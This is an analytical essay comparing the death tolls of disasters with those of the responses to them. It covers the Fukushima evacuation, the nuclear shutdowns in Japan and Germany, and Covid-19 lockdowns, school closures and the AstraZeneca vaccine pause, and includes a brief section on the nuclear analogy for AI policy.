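The earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Nearly all of them would have died even if there had been no nuclear plant on that coast, so they don't count as deaths from either the accident or the plant closures.

Radiation from the accident has killed very few people so far. The Japanese government has attributed one death to it, a plant worker with lung cancer, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no health damage among residents attributable to their exposure. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University projected about 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Their model uses the standard but hard-to-test assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at tiny doses. An extra 130 deaths would be too few to detect among the cancers that people in the region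 will get anyway.

The evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. In a summary of their research, the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the evacuation toll at 1,232, which matches a count published by the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* in 2015. Fukushima Prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, though not all of those people were fleeing radiation.

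*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), by the same economists, contains the best-known estimate of deaths from the loss of nuclear power in Japan.

| Cause | Deaths in Japan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake and tsunami | More than 18,000 | People found dead or still missing |
| Radiation | 1 so far, perhaps 130 eventually | Official attribution, then a model |
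| Evacuation and displacement | 1,232 to about 2,300 | Certificates issued case by case |
| Loss of nuclear power, 2011–14 | 1,280 in 21 cities, about 4,600 if the whole country responded alike | Statistical model |

The usual claim that "the shutdown killed more people than the accident" compares the last two rows, and so sets one response against another.

### Moving the old and sick

Japanese local authorities certify a death as disaster-related when a panel accepts that hardship after the disaster contributed to it. The family then receives a payment, which may encourage some doubtful claims. The total also includes tsunami survivors who died in cold shelters. But a comparison between prefectures suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused most of the disaster-related deaths in Fukushima. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 9,500 people in neighbouring Miyagi and about 1,600 in Fukushima,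 yet Miyagi has certified roughly 900 related deaths and Fukushima more than 2,300.

Most of the victims were old. According to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. About a year after the accident, nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 had died.

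*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers five nursing homes in Minamisoma. Of the 328 residents on the day of the earthquake, 75 died in the months that followed. The death rate was 2.68 times as high as in the previous five years, so about 28 deaths would have been expected at the earlier rate and about 47 were extra.

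The homes fared very differently. Three of them moved residents 300 km or more in unsuitable vehicles and without government help, to places that had only floor mattresses and received no medical supplies for three days. A fourth home, which had its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government support, moved its 87 residents once, and their death rate did not rise. The fifth home also had good vehicles and official support, but its residents were frailer and their death rate nearly quadrupled. The fourth home's result suggests that the manner of the move mattered more than the move itself, but the fifth home's result weakens that evidence.

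Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group of people who stayed, so they could not separate the effects of the evacuation from those of the shock of the earthquake or the shortages of food and fuel. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* reports a later study that had such a group, which followed 1,215 residents of care facilities until 2013. Those who moved at the time of the disaster had 3.37 times the mortality risk of those who did not. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 1.66 to 6.81, but even the lower end is a large increase.

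The hurried evacuation shortened these residents' lives much more than the radiation they avoided would have. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* compares the two dangers for 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes. The residents lost about 11,000 days of life in total to the evacuation, or roughly 58 each. If everyone had stayed until an orderly departure in June, residents and staff would have lost 27 days between them to radiation. Even at a dose of 100 millisieverts, far above what most people near the plant received, they would have lost 5,800 days. Cancer from radiation takes years to develop, and many people in their eighties die of something else first.

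### What officials knew in March 2011

The government ordered everyone within 3 km of the plant to leave on the evening of the earthquake. It extended the zone to 10 km early the next morning, and to 20 km that evening after an explosion wrecked the first reactor building. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors.

Officials could not know how much radioactive material would escape. The plant had lost power to many of its instruments, two more reactors were failing, and the pools of spent fuel seemed to be at risk. Two weeks into the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 170 km away would have to leave. Most of the radioactive material blew out to sea, partly by luck.

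Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimated that the evacuation prevented at most about 245 deaths from radiation. By that estimate, it killed at least five times as many people as it saved. But the estimate is based on the amount of radiation actually released. Ordering healthy adults and children out of the 20 km zone was reasonable given what people knew on 12 March, because it would have saved many lives if the release had been much larger.

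The argument is weaker for the nursing homes. All of those in Minamisoma were outside the 20 km zone, and most of their residents left about a week after the accident, when there was time to find proper vehicles and somewhere warm to go. The need for planning was also already known, since 54 of the prefecture's 59 municipalities reported in 2006 having evacuation strategies for elderly people. Staying was also dangerous because drivers were afraid to bring food, fuel and medicine into the area, but a government could have supplied eight nursing homes.

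The displacement also lasted much longer than the emergency, with some evacuation orders in force for more than a decade. In 2017, a British team led by the engineer Philip Thomas compared the life expectancy gained by avoiding radiation with the cost of relocation, and concluded that long-term relocation was not justified for any of the evacuees. Their method gives no weight to people's wish to avoid contaminated land, but the result suggests that evacuation orders that were sensible in the first week became harder to justify each year they stayed in force.

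### Japan: dearer electricity and colder homes

Nuclear power supplied nearly 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident. The reactors shut down one by one rather than by a single decision. Japanese reactors stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after Fukushima the authorities did not let them restart. The last one stopped in May 2012. Two ran again for 14 months, but after they stopped in September 2013, Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

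Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead. This cost more, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell and colleagues argue that households then used less electricity, including for heating, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. The link between less heating and more deaths is medically plausible, since cold rooms raise blood pressure, which increases the risk of heart attacks and strokes, especially in old people.

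The economists compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts, because so much else changed in Japan after March 2011 that simply comparing winters before and after would prove little. Prices rose unevenly because some regional power companies had used far more nuclear power than others. They found that cold weather became deadlier mainly where prices rose most, as would be expected if higher electricity prices cause deaths. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28% of the population.

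Their method assumes that nothing else made cold weather more dangerous in the same regions at the same time. The government's campaigns to save electricity, which were most intense where power was scarcest, may violate that assumption. In a 2023 study, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns raised mortality, mainly on very hot days, because people used their air conditioners less. This supports the idea that using less electricity can kill, but it also means that part of the effect attributed to prices may come from people doing what the government asked.

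The comparison with the accident is also fragile. The 1,280 deaths barely exceed the 1,232 from the evacuation, fall short once the 130 projected cancer deaths are added, and are far below the prefecture's current count. Neidell and colleagues were more cautious in 2020, writing that the shutdown's toll over four years was likely higher "if we extrapolate our estimates to the entire country". The abstract of the 2021 journal version no longer makes the comparison. Extrapolating gives about 4,600 deaths, but housing, incomes and heating may differ between the countryside and large cities. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, so it could be too low.

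Conca (2019) claimed in *Shutting Down All Of Japan's Nuclear Plants After Fukushima*, an opinion article first published by *Forbes*, that the closures had already killed more people than the earthquake and tsunami, whose combined death toll he put at about 20,000. He cited the new study in support, but even its extrapolated figure is less than a quarter of that toll.

The evidence so far does not settle whether Japan should have kept its reactors running. The accident showed that a large tsunami could disable every safety system at a Japanese plant, and a parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that the regulators had been too close to the industry to insist on better protection. Other plants on the coast might have had the same weakness, so a pause to check them was aimed at the actual cause of the disaster.

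A pause of several years is much harder to justify. Suppose the shutdown killed 4,600 people in four years, and another accident would have killed about as many as Fukushima did, roughly 2,400 including the evacuees. The shutdown would have had to prevent an accident every two years to save as many lives as it took. If it caused only the 1,280 deaths in the cities, it would have had to prevent one every seven or eight years. Japan had run reactors for more than 40 years with one disaster of that size.

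Comparing the monetary costs gives a similar result. The government put the extra cost of imported fuel in 2013 at about ¥3.6 trillion and the total cost of the Fukushima accident at about ¥23 trillion, so the shutdown would have had to prevent another such accident every six or seven years to justify its cost. The deaths in this account came from high electricity prices, so the government could also have taken the cheaper course of paying elderly households' winter electricity bills during the inspections.

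### Germany: coal in place of nuclear power

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated which power plants produced more electricity because the reactors had closed. Deschenes (2022) explains the method in *Out of phase*. The researchers collected data on German electricity production, prices and emissions from 2010 to 2019, and trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and transmission capacity.

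They then ran the model twice, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had kept running. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. Coal plants and electricity imports replaced most of the lost output. The economists calculated how much air pollution the extra coal produced, and how much that pollution increased the risk of death for people who breathed it.

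In their first version, a working paper from December 2019, they estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion a year (nearly €11 billion at the time). The deaths made up more than 70% of that cost, which implies a value of around $8 million per death. The published paper uses two more years of data and gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. News reports and campaigners often repeat the older figures, but the published range is the better guide.

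Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power. He said the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long run. Jarvis agreed that academics knew about the harm from coal, but said the German debate had mostly been about prices and carbon emissions and had neglected air pollution. Delucchi's point is fair as a matter of energy policy, but it does not justify Germany's decision, because if coal is obviously worse, Germany should have closed its coal plants first.

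### Would the German reactors have closed anyway?

The case against Germany is weakest on what would have happened without the accident. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a nuclear phase-out in 2000 and put it into law in 2002, capping how much more electricity each reactor could produce. Under that law, the last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the older reactors by eight years and the newer ones by 14, but it reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident.

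The response to Fukushima removed many years of nuclear output compared with the 2010 extension. Compared with the 2002 law, it mainly closed eight old reactors a few years early, one of which had not run since 2007 and another since 2009. The extension might not have survived anyway, since the opposition had promised to repeal it and the Social Democrats returned to government in 2013. Jarvis and colleagues measure the harm from losing the reactors, whatever the reason. The harm caused by the response to Fukushima is smaller, perhaps much smaller by the end of the decade.

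Wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, as defenders of the phase-out also point out, but the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Their growth offsets the closures only if the closures made Germany build renewables faster than it otherwise would have. Deschenes reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the economists allowed for such an acceleration.

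The closures may have added little to total European carbon emissions. German power stations need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the European Union limits the total number of allowances, so if a German coal plant uses more, somebody elsewhere in Europe has to emit less. But the limit was loose in the 2010s, when companies held a large surplus of unused allowances, and later reforms cancelled many of these. Some of Germany's extra emissions therefore probably did add to the world's total, though not necessarily all of them. The trading system does not offset deaths from air pollution in the same way, because soot and sulphur dioxide do most of their damage within a few hundred kilometres of the chimney. Still, if Polish coal plants ran less because German plants used more allowances, some people in Poland benefited.

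### The accidents that Germany avoided

The closures also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of new nuclear waste. By early 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, and two accidents had released large amounts of radioactive material, or one for every 7,250 years of reactor operation. At this rate, ten German reactors would have such an accident about once in 725 years.

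If an accident costs €200 billion, roughly the official figure for Fukushima, closing ten reactors avoids an expected loss of about €0.3 billion a year. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. For them to break even, an accident would have to cost between €2.2 trillion and €5.8 trillion, or accidents would have to happen at least ten times as often as in the past.

Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and an accident could do more harm in a country as densely populated as Germany. A 1992 German study put the cost of a worst-case accident at more than €5 trillion, which is within the break-even range. But a worst case is much rarer than an average severe accident, so combining its cost with the ordinary accident rate exaggerates the danger. Germany already had decades' worth of nuclear waste to bury, and closing the reactors early avoided only the waste they would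 have produced later. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the benefits of closing the reactors exceeded the costs.

Fukushima also gave little evidence about the safety of German reactors. None of them was at risk of a comparable tsunami, and in May 2011 the government's own reactor safety commission reported that they were better protected against flooding and power failure than the Japanese plant. Merkel said the accident had changed her view because it happened in such a technologically advanced country. That is a reasonable ground for trusting expert estimates less. It would have justified inspections and perhaps closing the weakest plants early, but not replacing nuclear power with coal, which was killing people every year.

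Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power station.

### Newer estimates and a partial return to nuclear power

Newer estimates of the German toll differ by a factor of about four. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) used hourly generation data and found 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable emissions. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, estimates more than 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026. The longer period explains only a little of the difference, since WePlanet's *Graveyard silence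 or calm before the storm?* estimated almost 20,000 deaths by 2023.

Both estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes of emissions, so the gap between them comes from how much pollution they attribute to the phase-out. The campaign report assumes that all 17 reactors would have kept producing as much as in 2010 until March 2026, and that coal replaced 98% of their output up to 2023. Even Merkel's extension would have let the oldest reactors close by around 2020, so 24,000 deaths is almost certainly too high an estimate of the 2011 decision's effect. The report's figure of €74 billion for carbon allowances has a similar problem, because it applies the 2025 price of €78 a tonne to years when an allowance often cost less than €10.

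The lower figure is closer to what Jarvis and colleagues found. In a paper published in August 2025, Tuomas Kaariaho also reported that deaths from non-communicable respiratory diseases rose after the phase-out. The phase-out probably killed thousands of people in Germany, more than the Fukushima evacuation did. Keeping the plants open would have avoided those deaths with at most a small increase in the risk of an accident.

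Japan has partly reversed its response, which was possible because it had paused its reactors and left them standing. By early 2026 it had restarted 15 of its 33 usable reactors, including one owned by Tepco, which ran Fukushima Daiichi. The government's energy plan of February 2025 dropped its earlier aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the nuclear exit a mistake, but Núñez-Mujica and colleagues report that it had not been reversed by March 2026 and that the demolition of the old plants makes restarts increasingly unlikely.

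### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the warning for AI

Earlier accidents may have had a larger effect by discouraging countries from building reactors. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, releasing little radiation and killing nobody. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 people within months and may eventually kill thousands through cancer.

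*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses this history as a warning about AI. It links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide and states that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. The commentary attributes the first figure to "statistical analysis" and names no study for either. The figures also measure different things, since the first is about how much was built and the second about how likely a country was to build at all.

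The first figure is a doubtful measure of the accident's effect. American utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, interest rates were high, and reactors were costing far more than their builders had promised. Worldwide, the number of reactors started each year had peaked in 1976. The economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei examined 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced new construction across the world, while Three Mile Island did not. After Chernobyl, cheap gas and the collapse of the Soviet Union would also have slowed construction somewhat.

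The accidents did lead to harm of the kind seen in Germany. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American power producer, shut two nuclear plants in 1985 under the stricter safety rules that followed Three Mile Island. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal replaced almost all of their output, and that babies born afterwards in the most polluted places weighed less.

In the full version of the commentary on Just Security, a law and policy website, the authors argue that one large AI disaster, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, could turn the public against AI and lead to rules that stifle it. They want the government to keep its own AI experts, test the most advanced models, collect incident reports in one place, and agree with companies in advance on who does what in a crisis. They suggest that collecting the reports centrally would let officials write rules for specific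 dangers instead of blanket restrictions.

These proposals are sensible even though the nuclear analogy is loose, because preventing a disaster is worthwhile for its own sake. Nuclear power was already in commercial trouble when the accidents happened, whereas companies are now investing enormous sums in AI, so a scare of the same size might slow AI much less. The harm from closing reactors also came mostly from the coal that replaced them, and it is not obvious what harmful substitute would replace AI systems if a government switched them off.

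## Did emergency measures against Covid-19 do more harm than good?

The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Some of those people died because of the emergency measures, for instance after missing a cancer diagnosis, but no credible estimate suggests that the measures killed more people than the virus did. Covid-19 differs from the September 11 attacks, which were over before any government responded. Most people who died of Covid-19 caught it after governments had begun to act, so the response could make the disaster itself larger or smaller.

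The dispute is therefore about particular measures and how long governments kept them. Restrictions in the spring of 2020 probably prevented more harm than they caused in countries where the virus was spreading fast. Keeping schools closed into 2021 and withholding the AstraZeneca vaccine from older people were probably overreactions in many places. Some governments also used their emergency powers for purposes that had little to do with the disease.

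### Three million lives saved, or a few thousand?

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) estimated that government measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020. *Did lockdowns work?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2023) estimated that lockdowns prevented between 4,000 and 23,000 deaths across Europe that spring. The first estimate is more than 100 times the second, mainly because the papers compare what happened with very different alternatives.

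Flaxman's team, most of them at Imperial College London, used recorded deaths to estimate how many people had been infected a few weeks earlier. From these infections, they estimated that the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, fell from about 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 by early May. They then reran their model with the reproduction number fixed at its starting value and counted the extra deaths.

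That second run assumes that people don't become more careful as deaths rise. The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths would be 0.8% of the population. If the virus kills about 1% of the people it infects, roughly four in five people would have had to catch it by early May. Many would have stayed at home long before then, whatever their government did. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge this and call the scenario "illustrative only". They also mention an error in the other direction, because the run leaves out the additional deaths that would have occurred once hospitals were overwhelmed.

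The model also allows the reproduction number to change only on dates when a government introduced a measure. If people became cautious in the same week, the model attributes the effect of their caution to the measure. On this basis the researchers found that lockdown cut transmission by 81%. But the reproduction number also fell below one in Sweden, which was one of the 11 countries and had no lockdown. Herby and colleagues point out that, under the model's assumptions, a ban on public events was useless in Denmark and extremely effective in Sweden. This is because the ban was Sweden's last major measure, and the model allows only the last measure's effect to differ between countries.

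The economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke wrote their book for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. They screened 19,646 studies and found 22 whose results they could combine. They excluded studies that used a modelled epidemic as the comparison, such as Flaxman's, and kept those that compared deaths in places with stricter and looser rules. Studies that used an index of overall strictness implied that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States reduced Covid-19 deaths by 3.2%. The figure was 2.0% in studies of stay-at-home orders, and 10.7% when the economists added up the effects of specific measures.

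These percentages measure the effect of doing more than the places that did least in the spring of 2020, not the effect of responding to the virus compared with not responding. Even in the places that did least, people were frightened and governments were telling them to keep their distance. The economists also count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, from a mask rule to an order to stay at home. This definition is open to the objection that it is too broad, which they partly address by giving a separate figure for stay-at-home orders.

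A harder problem is that governments imposed the strictest rules where the most people were dying. Herby and colleagues themselves show that stricter rules went with more deaths across 44 European countries and the American states. The studies try to correct for this by comparing trends before and after a measure, but if they correct too little, restrictions will look less effective than they were.

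The result also depends on which studies the economists included and how they weighted them. The first version, in January 2022, gave 0.2% for the strictness studies, and a revision four months later gave 3.2%. Critics complained that the analysis ignored many peer-reviewed papers. The economists also left out studies that compare a country with a weighted mixture of similar ones, arguing that many of these cover places the pandemic hit early and hard. Their book calls the effect of lockdowns "negligible", while the journal version, *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024), calls it "relatively small".

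The Royal Society's *COVID-19* (2023), a review by Britain's national academy of sciences, covers infections instead of deaths. It draws on six surveys of the published research and ranks social distancing, including stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings, as the most effective kind of measure. Stricter rules had larger effects. Nearly all the evidence was observational, and governments usually introduced several measures at once, so the reviewers could rarely isolate the effect of any one. They did not estimate lives saved or weigh any harm the measures did.

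| | Flaxman and colleagues | Herby and colleagues | Royal Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths | Deaths | Infections |
| Compared with | An epidemic in which nobody changes behaviour | Places with the fewest restrictions | Varies between studies |
| Voluntary caution | Credited to the measures | Mostly part of the baseline | Hard to separate |
| Result | 3.1 million deaths prevented in 11 countries | 2.0% to 10.7% fewer Covid-19 deaths | Less transmission, no estimate of deaths |

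Voluntary caution accounts for much of the gap between Flaxman's and Herby's estimates. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, but legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. Some of the remaining fall also depended on government action, because people were responding to official warnings and many could stay at home only because they were still being paid. Compulsory measures probably prevented far fewer deaths than Flaxman estimated, but they could easily have prevented several times as many as Herby estimated.

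### Sweden's excess deaths

Sweden provides a rough check on both estimates. It never ordered people to stay at home and kept schools open for children under 16, but it banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved older pupils to remote teaching for a time and stopped visits to care homes. If Sweden had lost the same share of its population as in Flaxman's scenario without measures, about 85,000 people would have died there by early May 2020, but fewer than 10,000 died of Covid-19 in all of 2020. Advice, limited restrictions and fear of the virus were evidently enough to avoid the worst case there.

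Excess deaths are a better measure than reported Covid-19 deaths, which countries counted differently. Sweden had 7.7% more deaths in 2020 than its average for the previous four years, according to figures Reuters compiled from European statistics. Spain, which had a strict lockdown, had 18.1% more. But Denmark had only 1.5% more, Finland 1.0%, and Norway none. If Sweden had matched Denmark's percentage, about 5,600 fewer Swedes would have died that year.

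Restrictions may not explain all of that difference. Herby and colleagues trace much of Sweden's early deaths to regions whose winter holiday fell in the last week of February, when skiers were bringing the virus home from the Alps. The gap between Sweden and its neighbours also later closed. Over 2020 to 2022, deaths in Sweden were about 4% above the 2017 to 2019 average. This was one of the smallest increases in Europe, although Sweden's exact rank depends on the baseline.

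Sweden, a rich country with many single-person households and high trust in its officials, got through the pandemic without a stay-at-home order and had fairly few excess deaths. This does not show that Britain or Italy could have done the same in March 2020, when the virus had already spread much further there, or that Sweden was right to do so little at the start. A Swedish commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on advice had been broadly correct, but that the country should have taken stronger measures in the first weeks.

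### Long school closures

Closing schools in March 2020 was a reasonable precaution, since children spread influenza efficiently and nobody yet knew how well they spread this virus. Denmark began reopening primary schools that April. Uganda, whose population is very young and therefore faced a low risk of death, kept its schools fully or partly closed for 83 weeks.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had fallen behind by 0.14 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.17). That loss equals roughly 35% of what children normally learn in a school year, and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile. Losses were larger in maths than in reading, and larger among poor children. Giorgio Di Pietro's meta-analysis of 39 studies, published the same year, found a slightly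 larger average loss of 0.19 standard deviations. Neither analysis provides much evidence about the poorest countries, where some of the longest closures took place.

Illness, bereavement and stress during the pandemic could have harmed learning even if every school had stayed open. In the United States, pupils whose schools mostly stayed open also fell behind, though by less than those taught remotely. But in Sweden, where primary schools stayed open, a study of about 97,000 pupils in their first three years of school found no loss in reading, which suggests that closures caused most of the learning loss in other countries.

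The benefits of closing schools are harder to measure, but they seem to have been modest. The Royal Society found that school closures were associated with fewer infections, but much less consistently than stay-at-home orders were. Kentaro Fukumoto and colleagues compared similar Japanese municipalities with open and closed schools in the spring of 2020 and found no evidence that closures slowed the virus. In Sweden, schools stayed open for 15-year-olds but not for 16-year-olds. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues found that parents whose children still attended had 17% higher odds of infection, and that teachers at open schools had about twice the odds of teachers at closed ones.

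Judging school closures requires weighing lost learning against lives saved. Suppose that keeping schools closed for a few more months makes a million pupils each lose a third of a year's learning. If this prevents 10,000 deaths, the loss is about 33 pupil-years of learning per death prevented, which most people would probably accept. The loss rises to about 3,300 pupil-years per death if only 100 deaths are prevented. The evidence on transmission suggests that closures lasting into 2021 were more likely to resemble the second case, especially once teachers could be vaccinated. Those closures probably did more harm than good, and officials had most of the relevant evidence by the autumn of 2020.

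### Suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine

On 11 March 2021, Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of dangerous blood clots. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. The German regulator knew of seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, three of them fatal, among 1.6 million people who had received the vaccine. That was several more than it would have expected by chance. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits exceeded its risks, and most of the larger countries resumed using it within days.

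The danger was real, but it depended heavily on age. In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a group of statisticians at Cambridge, compared the vaccine's benefits and harms over 16 weeks, assuming a fairly low rate of infection. For every 100,000 people in their sixties, the vaccine would prevent 14.1 admissions to intensive care and cause 0.2 cases of serious harm from clots. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases of harm.

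Pausing the vaccine for older people therefore did far more harm than good, since Europe was in another wave of infections. For young adults in a country with few infections and other vaccines available, stopping was sensible. The governments that suspended the vaccine did not distinguish between these cases at first. Within two months, France went from refusing it to people over 65 to refusing it to people under 55.

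Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations in France and Italy and found that the delay would cause many more deaths than blood clots from the vaccine, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. The direct toll was probably still small, because the pause was short and many of the people due for a dose that week were teachers and health workers under 65. The pause may have done more harm by reducing confidence in the vaccine. YouGov polling later that month found that 61% of people in France and 55% in Germany considered it unsafe, although trust in the other vaccines held up.

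### Powers that outlasted the emergency

Emergency powers also cause harm that death tolls do not measure. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree with no end date. This power ended in June, but the government declared a new state of emergency in November. In February 2022 it used its pandemic powers to restrict strikes by teachers. When the pandemic emergency ended that summer, the government declared another because of the war in Ukraine, which it was still renewing in 2025.

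The United States used a public health order, Title 42, to expel migrants at its borders more than 2.8 million times without the usual chance to claim asylum. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided in April 2022 that the order was no longer necessary, but a federal judge blocked its repeal. It stayed in force until May 2023, long after Americans had returned to restaurants and stadiums.

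Other countries gave their emergency powers back. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and its main temporary powers lapsed in March 2022. But the government imposed lockdowns under an older public health law. Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, her statement as chair of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, finds that using the older law allowed ministers to act quickly but reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. The inquiry recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use. An expiry date forces a government to justify its powers again if it wants to keep them, though a loyal parliament can keep renewing them, as in Hungary.

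### The cost of acting late

The same inquiry's main finding, however, published in November 2025, was that the four governments of the United Kingdom had done "too little, too late". Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which ministers did not act on clear warning signs from abroad. She reports that if England had locked down one week before 23 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in the first wave, up to 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

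Delaying a lockdown by a week can lengthen it by much more than a week. Suppose infections double every three and a half days without restrictions and halve every two weeks during a lockdown. A government that waits a week starts its lockdown with four times as many infections, so it needs two more halvings, or four more weeks of lockdown, to bring them down to the same level. The delay also adds three times as many infections as there were when the week began. The real effect in England was smaller, partly because official advice from 16 March had already slowed the spread.

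Hallett argues that governments should avoid lockdowns if at all possible, and that milder restrictions before 16 March 2020 might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), rejects the criticism that imposing the lockdown on 23 March was wrong. It found that the governments had no acceptable alternative by then because they had delayed acting.

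The government hesitated again that autumn, when the virus was far better understood. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's second national lockdown in November. Further hesitation over the more transmissible Alpha variant led to a third lockdown in January 2021, which closed schools again. Underreaction therefore caused some of English children's learning loss. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, though more than two million people in and around Glasgow spent three weeks under severe restrictions.

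Critics dispute the inquiry's figure of 23,000. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that two Oxford researchers, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The model came from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College, and Ferguson was also one of Flaxman's co-authors, so the two estimates are not independent. A 2021 paper by the group, with a similar central estimate, gave a range of roughly 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. An article in UnHerd (2025) argues that it is not credible that locking down one week earlier could have halved the deaths when Herby and colleagues found an average effect of about 3%.

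Both numbers can be right, because one compares stricter with looser rules across many places and the other compares two dates in one country where infections were growing very fast. The statistician Simon Wood raises a more serious doubt. His analysis of daily deaths suggests that infections in England were already falling before 23 March. If so, an earlier legal order would have saved fewer people than the model implies. Earlier warnings and advice would still have saved many, because people would have changed their behaviour sooner.

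Care homes suffered from both underreaction and overreaction. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the inquiry found social care was an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic and that restrictions on visits then did "immense" harm. The restrictions probably prevented some deaths, since the Royal Society's reviewers often found fewer outbreaks in homes that limited visitors. But many residents had only months to live, and for them a few months without their families was a very great loss.

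### Macedo and Lee on the neglect of costs

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the most thorough case that governments failed to weigh such costs. They point out that expert reports before the pandemic described the evidence for most restrictions as weak and warned of social harm. A 2019 World Health Organization report on pandemic influenza advised against border closures and the quarantine of exposed people in any circumstances. Governments set this advice aside within weeks in early 2020. Macedo and Lee also compare American states and find no clear link between the length of restrictions and Covid-19 deaths before vaccines arrived. They accuse scientists, journalists and officials of treating reasonable dissent as dangerous, which they say harmed poor families and children in particular.

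Defenders of the measures can reply that the earlier plans concerned influenza, and that weak evidence for a measure is different from evidence that it fails. In March 2020, officials could see hospitals in northern Italy running out of beds. Defenders can also question the comparison between states. More than 40 states issued stay-at-home orders that spring, so the early differences were smaller than the later political quarrel suggests, and New York had a huge outbreak before its order took effect. Goolsbee and Syverson's results also imply that people in lightly regulated states were taking their own precautions, which a comparison of official rules would miss.

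Critics also doubt the main alternative proposed at the time, which was to shield the old and let the virus spread among the young. Many old people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who travel between homes. Sweden tried to protect its care homes, but many people still died in them.

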